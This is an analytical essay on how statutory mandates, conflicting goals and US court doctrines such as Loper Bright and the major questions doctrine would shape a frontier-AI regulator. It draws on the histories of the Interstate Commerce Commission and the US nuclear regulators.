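# Statutory regulators for frontier AI: ambiguous mandates, conflicting goals and court challenges

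## How remit, goals and courts shape a new regulator

A statutory regulator is a public body whose existence, duties and powers come from legislation. Most rich countries have one for medicines, one for aviation and one for nuclear power. Regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is at an earlier stage. The European Union has an AI Office, a few American states have given public bodies duties over the largest developers, and members of Congress have proposed a federal regulator. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them and the size of the company that built them.

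The drafters of an act creating a regulator have to define its remit (the subjects, firms and activities over which it has authority), its powers and its goals. Powers range from demanding documents to fining a firm or issuing an emergency order, which restricts a product before a full proceeding. A legislature usually wants safety, growth, competition and perhaps national security, and the regulator eventually has to serve one of these goals at the expense of another.

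A firm that objects to a regulator's decision can usually ask for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the regulator acted within its powers, followed a fair procedure and had adequate reasons. The discussion below focuses mainly on US law on judicial review because the Supreme Court rewrote much of it between 2022 and 2026. British and EU courts apply their own tests.

### Three kinds of ambiguity

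A mandate is ambiguous when reasonable readers can apply it in materially different ways. This can happen for three reasons, which judges treat differently.

- A vague standard is a test with no clear line. Example, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024): the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must regulate certain power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".
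- An unstated power is a tool on which the statute is silent. Example, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026): in an emergency a president may "regulate" imports, with no mention of tariffs.
- Unranked goals are aims with no order of priority. Example, from Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023): two senators wanted a digital regulator to promote free speech, competition, privacy and national security, and to prevent online harm.

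One act can easily contain an unclear standard, an unclear power and conflicting goals. Suppose a legislature told an AI regulator to keep the risks of frontier models reasonable, encourage innovation and oversee developers. The legislature would have left unclear how much risk is reasonable and whether overseeing a developer includes ordering it to withdraw a model. If withdrawing a model would reduce the risk but cripple the country's best laboratory, the regulator would also have two conflicting goals and no instruction for choosing between them.

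### Why legislatures leave the gaps

Some ambiguity in statutes is accidental, but some is needed to win a majority. Two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, took part in the negotiations over the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Justice Antonin Scalia later called a "model of ambiguity". Writing for Brookings, they agree with him and add that the ambiguous parts were essential to getting the votes. Precise wording would have made it clear to some of those involved that they had lost.

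The sponsors of the digital regulator also argued that Congress is too slow and lacks the technical expertise to do the job itself. Justice Elena Kagan has made the related point that when Congress drafts broadly, it does so to give agencies flexibility to handle problems it cannot foresee.

Political scientists have tried to turn these observations into a theory. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, in *Delegating Powers* (1999), compare Congress to a firm deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details itself, which takes committee time and bargaining, or leave them to an agency and risk that the agency departs from what Congress wants. They argue that legislators delegate until the risk of delegating more outweighs the time and bargaining it would save. Epstein and O'Halloran studied major post-war American laws and found more delegation in technical fields, and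 less when the president and Congress belonged to different parties. John Huber and Charles Shipan, in *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), used the length of a statute as a rough measure of how tightly it binds officials. Across American states and parliamentary democracies, they found that legislators wrote longer laws when they disagreed with the executive and had the capacity to draft the detail.

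For frontier AI, these findings support opposite approaches. The technical nature of the subject favours giving the regulator broad authority, while mistrust of the executive favours keeping that authority narrow. A legislature that strongly mistrusts the executive may want to write detailed instructions but have too few technical staff to do so.

In *Loper Bright*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that many or perhaps most statutory ambiguities may be unintentional, because Congress either could not answer the question or never considered it. This is compatible with the work of Epstein, O'Halloran, Huber and Shipan, who measured how much discretion a whole statute leaves to officials. A legislature can intend to leave a lot of discretion without foreseeing any particular gap. Given the Court's view, though, a legislature that wants the regulator to fill a gap is much safer saying so in the statute.

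### What counts as early success

Early effectiveness is what a regulator achieves in roughly its first ten years. Indicators include the number of rules in force, orders obeyed and cases won, and the reduction in harm where that can be measured, but each is misleading on its own.

The number of rules an agency issues is a poor measure of what it achieves, because the agency may write down what the industry already does, or issue a demanding rule and never enforce it. Compliance is no better a measure when the orders cost firms nothing. An agency's record in court can also mislead, because an agency that attempts little loses few cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) suggests that agencies may respond to stricter courts by giving up expansive readings of their statutes. If they do, their success rate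 in court could hold steady while their reach shrinks.

Reduced harm is what matters, but it is the hardest result to attribute to anyone. Accident rates can fall because technology improves or because the riskiest firms go bankrupt. Attribution is even harder for rare disasters. Suppose that, with no regulator, a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. A decade would still pass without a disaster about 82% of the time (0.98^10), so a clean first decade is very weak evidence that a regulator of catastrophic risk has had any effect. Near misses are more frequent and so more informative, but the number reported tends to jump when a new regulator starts asking for reports.

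The measures work better in combination. A regulator that issued costly orders, saw firms obey them and won some cases it might have lost has a stronger record than one that won every case but did little else.

### Who may sue, and whether the rule waits

An American agency normally makes a rule by publishing a draft, inviting comments and issuing a final text. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how courts may review the rule.

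A challenger must show that the rule injures it, which a developer that has to comply can easily do. Third parties may qualify too. Ballotpedia's *Overview of implications for the administrative state* lists rulings from the Supreme Court's 2024–25 term that made it easier for them to challenge agencies. Fuel producers, for instance, may contest emissions rules that apply to carmakers. By the same logic, a cloud provider might sue over duties that fall on an AI developer.

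Old rules can still be challenged in court. *After Chevron*, by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, explains that three days after *Loper Bright*, the Court held that the time limit for suing runs from the day a rule injures the challenger, however old the rule is. A company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule from 2028. A firm may also wait to challenge a rule until someone enforces it against the firm. The Federalist Society points to *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), in which the Court held that the FCC's reading of a telephone-marketing statute did not bind judges in later enforcement cases.

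Challengers must still pick the right court. Two small businesses brought the case that became *Learning Resources*, against tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the 1977 emergency statute. They won in a federal district court in Washington. Other businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade and also won. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the tariffs were unlawful, but ordered the first case dismissed because the district court lacked jurisdiction.

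Litigation takes years, so whether a rule applies in the meantime can matter more than the final judgment. A court can stay the rule, or suspend it until judgment. Judges mainly consider how likely the challenger is to win and whether it would otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. In 2016 the Supreme Court stayed the Clean Power Plan, EPA's climate rule for power stations, and the plan never took effect. The tariffs, by contrast, remained in force during the lawsuits. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the government collected more than $200 billion before it lost, and officials were still working through the refunds months afterwards. A long stay would be especially damaging for an AI regulator, since developers would have replaced the models that prompted the rule by the time the stay ended.

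### Questions of law: from Chevron to Loper Bright

When a court decides a case, it separates questions of law from questions of policy and fact. For forty years, American judges deferred generously to agencies even on questions of law.

The practice came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a dispute about the words "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. EPA had let states treat a whole industrial plant as one source of pollution, so a company could alter a single piece of equipment without first getting a permit. The Court resolved the case in two steps. A judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question and, if it had, applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The justices reasoned, as Bamberger and colleagues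 recount, that agencies are better placed than judges to reconcile "manifestly competing interests" because they have expertise and answer to an elected president. In effect, *Chevron* let an agency settle some conflicts between goals itself when the statute's wording was ambiguous.

*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. Some fishing boat operators objected when the National Marine Fisheries Service required them to pay for the observers monitoring their catch. The trial judge thought the statute clearly allowed the charge, while the appeals court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency. In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three and sent the case back. The majority took literally the APA's instruction that the reviewing court "decide all relevant questions of law", and concluded that even an ambiguous statute has a best reading, which judges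 must find.

Kagan's dissent focused on whether judges are competent to decide the technical questions they would now face, such as when an amino acid polymer counts as a protein. The majority replied that courts handled technical statutes before 1984 and can draw on the agency's knowledge. Under *Skidmore*, a 1944 case, courts may also give an agency's reading some weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. But they don't have to accept that reading, and agencies had won more often under *Chevron* than under *Skidmore*. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain good law unless a challenger has a reason to reopen them beyond their reliance on *Chevron*.

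Mendelson (2024), in *Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears*, argues that the Court has strengthened the features of *Skidmore* that penalise change, as part of a wider hostility to new policy. An agency will therefore do best if it reads its statute carefully in its first year and keeps to that reading. This is awkward for a regulator of fast-moving technology such as AI, which will have more to explain if it learns something in its fourth year and changes its mind about what the statute covers.

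### What stays with the agency

Agencies can still have discretion after *Loper Bright*. The majority accepted that the best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the agency a choice. The court then sets the outer limits of that choice and checks the agency's reasoning within them.

The opinion's examples show that Congress can give a regulator this discretion in a few words. One statute requires operators of nuclear facilities to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by regulations of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Without that reference to regulations, a judge would have the final say on what the phrase means. Looser terms such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" can also signal discretion. So a vague standard does not necessarily weaken a regulator's position in court, and may strengthen it.

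How far this goes is disputed. Hickman and Wildermuth argue in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* that delegation has replaced ambiguity as the test of whether a question belongs to the judge or the agency. They sort grants of rulemaking power by their wording. In a specific grant, Congress tells the agency to make rules on a named matter. A general or "housekeeping" grant allows the agency to make rules to carry out the act, and a hybrid grant combines the two. Hickman and Wildermuth would have judges apply the more restrained review to specific and hybrid grants, and decide for themselves when the agency has only a general one. This is a scholarly proposal that no court has to adopt, but a drafter loses nothing by wording grants with it in mind.

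Courts also leave fact-finding largely to the agency. In formal proceedings, a court overturns a finding of fact only if it lacks substantial evidence. If a statute covers models above a certain level of dangerous capability, a judge may decide what the statute means by capability, but would give much more weight to the regulator's finding that a particular model has reached that level.

The agency must also give reasons for its decisions. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The federal car-safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Under a new administration it dropped the requirement, reasoning that manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. Under *State Farm*,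 a decision fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to credit. This requirement also protects existing regulation, because an agency must justify repealing a rule as well as making one.

Courts also deal with most unranked goals through reasoned-decision review. A judge will seldom rule that safety outranks innovation when Congress has not said so. But if Congress listed both goals, a regulator that fails to discuss one of them has ignored an important aspect of the problem. Each extra goal in the statute is therefore another subject the agency must discuss in every major decision, and it gives challengers another possible ground for a lawsuit.

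### Major questions and nondelegation

Agencies fare worst when they claim a large power that Congress did not spell out. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Clean Power Plan. Congress had told EPA to set standards that reflected the "best system of emission reduction", and EPA interpreted "system" to include moving electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. As Mendelson describes it, the Court conceded that the word could cover this, but it struck down the plan anyway. Under what the majority named the major questions doctrine, an agency needs "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of vast economic or political significance. The plan's novelty was a large part of the case against it. The Court had already applied much the same reasoning to a pandemic ban on evictions, which health officials had based on a power to take measures "necessary to prevent" the spread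 of disease.

The two former FCC officials, writing for Brookings in 2023, predicted serious trouble for AI regulation because nobody could say in advance what counted as a major question, so every well-funded litigant would claim to have one. They might have put more emphasis on a new agency's lack of past practice, which also means that its first use of any broad power is bound to be novel.

The major questions doctrine now looks less secure. In *Learning Resources*, six justices held that the emergency statute did not authorise tariffs, but only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. The three also wrote that emergency statutes are not exempt from it. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Ronald Levin, a specialist in administrative law, writes in The Regulatory Review that Barrett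 now treats the doctrine as ordinary interpretation too, which makes her support for it nominal at best. According to the Yale blog Notice & Comment, most of the justices do not consider significance alone enough to trigger the doctrine.

This gives drafters only limited comfort. The six justices found no power to tax in a list of nine verbs that included "investigate", "block", "regulate" and "prohibit". They added that when Congress grants the power to impose tariffs, it does so clearly and with limits. Three of the six reached this result without needing the major questions doctrine. An AI statute that lists many powers but omits the power to halt a deployment would therefore invite the same argument, whatever happens to that doctrine. The argument would be weaker, because halting a product is much closer to ordinary regulation than taxing one, but the regulator would still have to answer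 it.

Clear wording could in principle run into the opposite objection, that Congress has given away too much. The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand over its legislative power, but Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a nondelegation challenge to the Universal Service Fund, which pays for telecoms services out of a charge that the FCC sets. Feldman (2025), in *Federal agencies notch a win from Supreme Court*, notes that three conservative justices joined Kagan's opinion for a majority of six. A broad standard is therefore very unlikely to be unconstitutional merely for being broad. Congress can leave the amount of a charge to the agency's judgement as long as it explicitly grants the power to set it.

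The law on agency fines is less settled. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Court held that a firm facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury, which the Securities and Exchange Commission's in-house tribunal could not provide. Two years later, in *FCC v. AT&T*, eight justices upheld the FCC's procedure for imposing penalties. *A Small Win for Agency Adjudication* (Wiener, 2026) argues that this ruling leaves unclear when an agency can impose penalties without a jury. The next case concerns the Labor Department's power to penalise employers who underpay workers on temporary visas. After the hearing on 10 November 2026, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (Totenberg and Hopz, 2026) reported that the justices seemed divided. Until the Court decides, anyone designing a regulator with its own power to fine cannot be sure that the power would survive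 a court challenge.

### After a loss

When an agency loses, the court usually vacates the rule, which removes it for everyone. In June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted universal injunctions, orders that stop the government from applying a policy to anybody, but it did not restrict vacatur under the APA. IBTimes UK's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts'* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked the Court on 14 October 2026 to restrict vacatur too, in a case about surprise medical bills. The justices will probably decide early in 2027 whether to hear it. If the department prevails, an unlawful rule could continue to bind every firm except those that sued. Levin objected, in The Straits Times' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges*, that a car-safety rule cannot sensibly apply to only some manufacturers. The change might matter less for frontier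 AI, because there are few developers and all of them can afford to join the lawsuit.

An agency that loses in court can try again with better reasons or under a different statute. After *Learning Resources*, President Trump reimposed some tariffs under other laws, and new lawsuits followed.

The government can also let a rule be struck down by declining to defend it. On 22 June 2026 Texas sued over a 2024 rule that let immigration judges set cases aside without deciding them. The Justice Department agreed that the rule was unlawful, and a judge vacated it nationwide by consent the same day. Several cities tried to intervene to defend the rule, but the trial judge refused them, and on 27 October the Supreme Court declined to suspend the judgment while they appealed, as IBTimes UK's *US Supreme Court Hands Trump Immigration Win* (2026) reports. An independent commission might once have defended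 its rule without the administration's support, but in June 2026 the Court struck down most limits on a president's power to dismiss such commissioners, as NPR's *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* (2026) reports. The Texas judgment also bars federal officials from issuing a similar rule without express authority from Congress, so unless a court lifts that bar, a later administration will need a new statute to restore the rule.

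## The Interstate Commerce Commission, 1887–1910

The Interstate Commerce Commission was the first independent US federal regulatory commission. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railroads, but for almost twenty years it could not reliably force them to lower their rates. Shippers complained about high rates and, at least as bitterly, about unequal ones. Railroads competed hard for traffic between large cities served by several lines and made up the lost revenue by charging more in towns with only one. A merchant could therefore pay more to send goods part of the way along a line than a rival paid for the whole journey.

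Several states had tried to control railroad rates. In the *Wabash* case of 1886, the Supreme Court held that states could not regulate journeys across state lines, so only Congress could act. By then, members of Congress had introduced more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act*. The House preferred a list of forbidden practices for the ordinary courts to enforce, while the Senate wanted a commission and looser rules. The final act was a compromise.

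### What Congress gave the Commission

The *Interstate Commerce Act* of February 1887 required every railroad rate to be "reasonable and just". Railroads could not give secret discounts, unduly favour one town over another, or divide traffic among themselves (pooling). Section 4 prohibited them from charging more for a shorter journey than for a longer one on the same line if both took place "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions".

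The National Archives' *Milestone Documents* notes that the law's terms often contradicted one another. The clearest conflict was between competition and equal treatment, and Congress did not rank the two goals. The ban on pooling pushed railroads to compete, but competition for the big cities' traffic was the main reason small towns paid higher rates.

The Commission had five members with six-year terms, no more than three from the same party. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Commission could demand documents, testimony and annual accounts, and investigate a railroad with or without a complaint. At first the Secretary of the Interior had to approve its expenses and staff pay, but Congress ended that requirement in 1889.

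If the commissioners found a violation, they could order the railroad to stop and to compensate the shipper, but they could not enforce the order. When a railroad ignored it, the Commission or the shipper had to petition a federal circuit court. The judge treated the Commission's findings as prima facie evidence, which stood unless the railroad disproved them, but could also open a new inquiry. The railroad faced a penalty for disobeying the order, of up to $500 a day, only after the judge had issued an injunction.

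Congress also did not specify what the Commission could do about a rate that was too high. The railroads set their own rates, printed them and filed them with the Commission, and could raise them on ten days' notice. No clause mentioned the Commission setting rates, but the commissioners began setting them over the railroads' protests.

### New evidence in court

Since the circuit court could hear new evidence, a railroad had good reason to save its best witnesses for the judge. The commissioners would then decide on partial evidence and look careless when the court saw the rest. George Edmunds, who had been a senator when the act passed and argued for the Commission in 1897, accused the railroads of doing this routinely. The U.S. Supreme Court had criticised the practice in *Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1896) but did not bar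 the late evidence.

That case, known as the Social Circle case after a small town in Georgia, also shows how long enforcement took. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's account, a Cincinnati buggy maker complained in October 1889. The final ruling came in March 1896, almost six and a half years later. A railroad could profit from such a delay even if it expected to lose.

### The Maximum Rate case

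The most damaging decision was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway Company* of May 1897, usually called the Maximum Rate case. Merchants in Cincinnati and Chicago had complained that they paid too much to ship goods to southern markets, compared with their eastern rivals. Edmunds gave the example of freight to Knoxville, which travelled 763 miles from New York, by the railroads' own method of counting, for 100 cents per hundred pounds. From Chicago it travelled 560 miles for 116 cents.

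In 1894 the Commission found the rates unreasonable and set ceilings for six classes of freight from the two cities to eight southern destinations. The rate for the top class of goods from Cincinnati to Knoxville would have fallen from 76 cents to 53. When the railroads did not comply, the Commission sued, and the appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether the Commission had the power to make such an order.

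The Commission inferred its power to set rates from two clauses. Section 1 prohibited unreasonable rates, and an 1889 amendment told the Commission to "execute and enforce" the act. Edmunds argued that nobody can enforce a duty to charge a reasonable rate without deciding what rate is reasonable. Without that power, an order would be little more than "a moral lecture". He claimed authority only to settle the rate in a particular dispute after a hearing, not to write railroad tariffs in general.

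The Court rejected this, with Justice John Marshall Harlan alone dissenting. Justice David Brewer gave four main reasons:

- Judging a past rate is a judicial act, but prescribing a future one is legislative. Brewer thought the second power so vast that a court should never find it by implication. He even counted the fact that lawyers were still arguing about it as evidence that Congress had not granted it.
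- Legislatures knew how to grant the power. Brewer quoted laws from eleven states that let officials set or revise rates in plain words, and contrasted them with weaker laws in five others.
- Congress had let railroads change their rates on notice, without asking for approval. This made little sense if the Commission could fix the same rates for the future.
- The Commission itself had written in July 1887, a few months after its creation, that it had no general power to make rates.

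Brewer also answered Edmunds's narrower claim. He noted that the Commission could open inquiries on its own initiative and that this one order already covered twenty or more companies. If the power existed at all, he reasoned, the Commission could use it to set every interstate rate in the country.

The comparison with state laws is the best of these arguments. The first is much weaker because it treats doubt about a statute as a reason to rule against the regulator, a presumption the major questions doctrine later revived. But even a judge without that presumption might have sided with the railroads, because much of the act assumed that they would set the rates.

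After the ruling, the Commission could still find that a shipper had paid too much, but it could not set the rate for future shipments. A railroad could therefore cut a cent from a rate the Commission had found too high and wait for someone to bring another case.

### Alabama Midland

Six months later the Commission lost most of its control over unequal rates when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway Company*. The case arose from a complaint made in June 1892 by the board of trade of Troy, Alabama. Trains from the east passed through Troy on the way to Montgomery, 52 miles further on, but phosphate rock cost $3.22 a ton to ship to Troy and $3.00 to Montgomery. Cotton going the other way cost 47 cents per hundred pounds to ship from Troy and 40 cents from Montgomery. In 1893 the Commission ordered the railroads to stop charging Troy more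 than Montgomery on these routes.

The railroads relied on the words "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". Montgomery had more railroads than Troy and a river that boats could use all year, so a railroad that raised its Montgomery rates would lose the traffic. The Court agreed that competition could make the circumstances dissimilar, but said it was not an automatic excuse and that judges had to weigh it in each case.

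This still removed most of the force of section 4. Railroads charged less for longer journeys mainly because they faced competition at the far end, and they could now cite that competition as a defence.

As a fallback, the Commission argued that a railroad had to ask before departing from the rule, because Section 4 allowed the Commission to grant exemptions "in special cases". The Court held that a railroad could judge for itself whether circumstances differed and defend its decision later. The Commission's own first chairman, Thomas Cooley, had already accepted competition as a possible excuse in 1887 and written that railroads needed no prior permission. When his colleagues tried to narrow the excuse in a later case, the railroads could quote Cooley against them.

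The justices also confirmed that judges could hear new evidence and decide the whole dispute afresh. The trial judge had dismissed the suit after remarking that the case before him differed from the one the Commission had heard. On this point the Court followed the statute, in which Congress had told circuit courts to make whatever inquiries they thought necessary. Harlan, dissenting again, wrote that the Court's decisions had gone far to make the Commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

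### Fifteen losses in sixteen cases?

Histories often repeat that the Commission lost 15 of its 16 Supreme Court cases by 1905. *The Interstate Commerce Act*, a short account on a University of Groningen website, gives these numbers for rate cases and names no source. It also describes the cases as railroads' appeals, although the Commission brought the appeal in *Alabama Midland*. An encyclopedia entry, *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific Railway*, says instead that the Commission won only one appeal between 1897 and 1906, and it doesn't identify an original tally either.

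The figure cannot be right for all the Commission's cases, because it won *Brimson* in 1894 and *Baird* in 1904, both about its power to compel testimony and documents. The figure could still be right for orders about rates, but that depends on which cases are included and how split decisions are scored. In the Social Circle case, the Commission lost on the rate to Atlanta but won on the discrimination against Social Circle. On the day of the Maximum Rate decision, the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a second dispute, between a railroad and a fruit growers' exchange. The Court also ruled against the Commission that day in *ICC v. Detroit, G.H. & M. Ry. Co.*, which concerned free delivery by cart in one town but not in another.

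The score of 15 to 1 also depends on where the count ends. Ballotpedia's *New York, New Haven and Hartford Railroad Company v. Interstate Commerce Commission* records that the Court ruled 9–0 against a railroad in February 1906. In May the Commission lost the U.S. Supreme Court case *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Lake Shore and Michigan Southern Railway Company* (1906) only because the justices divided equally, which left the lower court's judgment in place. The Commission plainly lost most of its important rate cases, but the exact score is much less certain, and the two rulings of 1897 are better evidence of its weakness.

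### How Congress repaired the act

In the Congressional Record (1905), a Democrat reminded his colleagues that their party had campaigned for a stronger Commission since 1896. President Theodore Roosevelt, a Republican, took up the cause. The railroads resisted, partly by proposing alternatives. Hines (1905), a pamphlet by the railroad lawyer Walker D. Hines, asked whether the courts could correct unreasonable rates instead of the Commission. Other members of Congress cared most about what happened to an order during an appeal, and one speaker in a House debate thought the main need was to keep it in force until a court found it unreasonable and unlawful (Congressional Record, 1905).

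The Hepburn Act of June 1906 gave the Commission express power to replace an unreasonable rate with a maximum rate for the future, after a complaint and a hearing. Orders could take effect after thirty days without a court's approval, and each violation could cost a railroad $5,000. A railroad that objected now had to sue and persuade a judge to suspend the order. Congress kept the vague standard of reasonableness it had set in 1887.

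Senators argued for months over whether judges should re-examine the Commission's findings or check only that it had stayed within its powers. The new act they passed let railroads go to court but left that question unresolved.

The Supreme Court settled how far courts could review the Commission's orders in *ICC v. Illinois Central* (1910). A railroad had challenged an order about how it distributed coal cars among mines during shortages, and the Court upheld the order. It held that judges could ask whether the Commission had exceeded its constitutional or statutory authority, or used it so unreasonably as to amount to the same thing, but could not overturn an order because they thought it unwise.

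Merrill (2011), in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model*, describes this as an improvised retreat. He argues that aggressive review of the Commission had provoked a political crisis, and that the justices responded by treating it much as an appeals court treats a trial court. The Commission gathered the evidence and found the facts, while judges worked from its record and still had the final say on law. It therefore no longer helped a party to withhold evidence from the Commission and save it for the judge. Halbhuber, in *The State-Law Origins of the Appellate Review Model*, agrees that courts changed how they treated the Commission but disputes the model's origin, tracing it to nineteenth-century state courts, a possibility Merrill had left open.

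In response to *Alabama Midland*, Congress used the Mann-Elkins Act of June 1910 to delete the words about similar circumstances from section 4. A railroad now needed the Commission's permission to charge more for a shorter journey than for a longer one. The act also let the Commission suspend a proposed increase while it investigated, and made the railroad prove that the increase was reasonable. In 1914 the Supreme Court rejected the railroads' argument that the new section 4 gave legislative power to the Commission.

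The effect is clearest in the Commission's biggest decisions. The 96 rate ceilings it set in 1894 never bound any railroad. In February 1911 it refused general rate increases requested by eastern and western railroads, and the refusals held. They may not have benefited the public. The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that such refusals deprived the railroads of investment before the First World War.

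### How much the courts explain

Harlan blamed the courts for the Commission's weakness. A rival view is that Congress never meant it to be strong. The act's lack of wording on rates and the Commission's own disclaimer of 1887 support this view, as does the nine years Congress took after the Maximum Rate case to grant a power it could have granted in one sentence. But inaction is weak evidence of intent, because a few well-placed opponents can block a bill. The members of Congress in 1887 probably did not agree on what they were creating. Some wanted effective control of rates, others wanted a body that would investigate and publicise abuses, and the wording let both groups vote for the act.

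The historian Gabriel Kolko argued instead, in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1965), that the railroads themselves wanted federal regulation to protect them from price wars and from the states. Some evidence from the 1880s supports this. Strub, in a student paper from the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse, writes that rates had fallen 20% by 1886 and that many railroad managers thought regulation was inevitable and wanted to shape it. But the managers who accepted a commission in 1887 did not necessarily want one that could set prices, and the industry's campaign of 1905 is hard to explain if they did. Kolko's argument also fits the litigation well, since a railroad could welcome a law against secret discounts, which cost it money, and still go to court over any order that cut its rates.

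The Commission may have influenced rates even before Congress strengthened it. The economist Paul MacAvoy's *The Economic Effects of Regulation* (1965), a study of grain traffic between Chicago and the east coast, found that the railroads' cartel held its prices better in the first years after 1887, and that price-cutting returned as the courts weakened the Commission. If MacAvoy is right, early regulation on these long routes helped the railroads more than their customers, and the court rulings changed what railroads did.

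Court decisions explain much of the Commission's weakness between 1897 and 1906, but the wording of the 1887 Act made those decisions easy to reach. The vague exception in section 4 did more harm than the phrase "reasonable and just", because railroads could apply the exception first and the courts made the final decision on it. The Commission used essentially the same "reasonable and just" standard to much greater effect once it had express power to set rates.

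## The US nuclear regulators

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had the express powers that the early Interstate Commerce Commission lacked. From 1954, no company could build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without the AEC's permission. But Congress also expected the AEC to create a nuclear industry. In 1974 Congress gave the safety work to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since 2024, Congress and the president have pressed the NRC to approve reactors faster.

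### Two goals in one statute

Congress set up the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), forecasts of energy demand gave no reason to hurry the development of nuclear power, and officials were more worried about Britain or the Soviet Union getting ahead.

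The U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) includes an instruction to "encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" for peaceful purposes. That instruction is still in the U.S. Code (2023). Congress also found in the act that private use had to be regulated "to protect the health and safety of the public".

On paper, Congress ranked these aims. The AEC was to encourage the industry only as far as national defence and public safety allowed. Another clause required it to license research and development reactors with only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would still protect the public.

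The ranking settled little because Congress did not define how much safety was enough. The AEC had to find that a reactor would provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before it could operate, but the AEC also decided what was adequate. Commissioners who badly wanted a reactor could judge it safe enough without breaking any rule.

The AEC had reasons to want reactors built. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, threatened to make the government build prototypes if private firms were slow. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that the new technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Walker and Wellock argue that the AEC saw growth as the more immediate need, though they do not accuse it of neglecting safety. They also argue that officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve the safety problems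 than to assume that companies would build the plants.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes, and engineers knew much less about it than about ordinary reactors. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public.

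While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve construction, on condition that the company prove the reactor safe before running it. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit so early, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". The AEC refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only in confidence.

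The Joint Committee's staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory agency could recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the advisory panel a statutory body in 1957, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and ordered a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because the same bill included accident insurance that it wanted, with the government covering $500 million for each reactor on top of the $60 million that private insurers would provide.

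Three labour unions challenged the permit, arguing that the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. An appeals court agreed, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co v. International Union* (1961).

The statute required the AEC to find adequate protection before a reactor could operate, but did not specify what the agency had to find before construction. The AEC supplied a standard by regulation, allowing a provisional permit if it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of the same general type could run safely at the site. Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice William Brennan accepted this, partly because the technology was changing fast and engineers might solve problems during construction. He also gave weight to the AEC's early reading of a new statute and to the Joint Committee's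 long acceptance of the practice.

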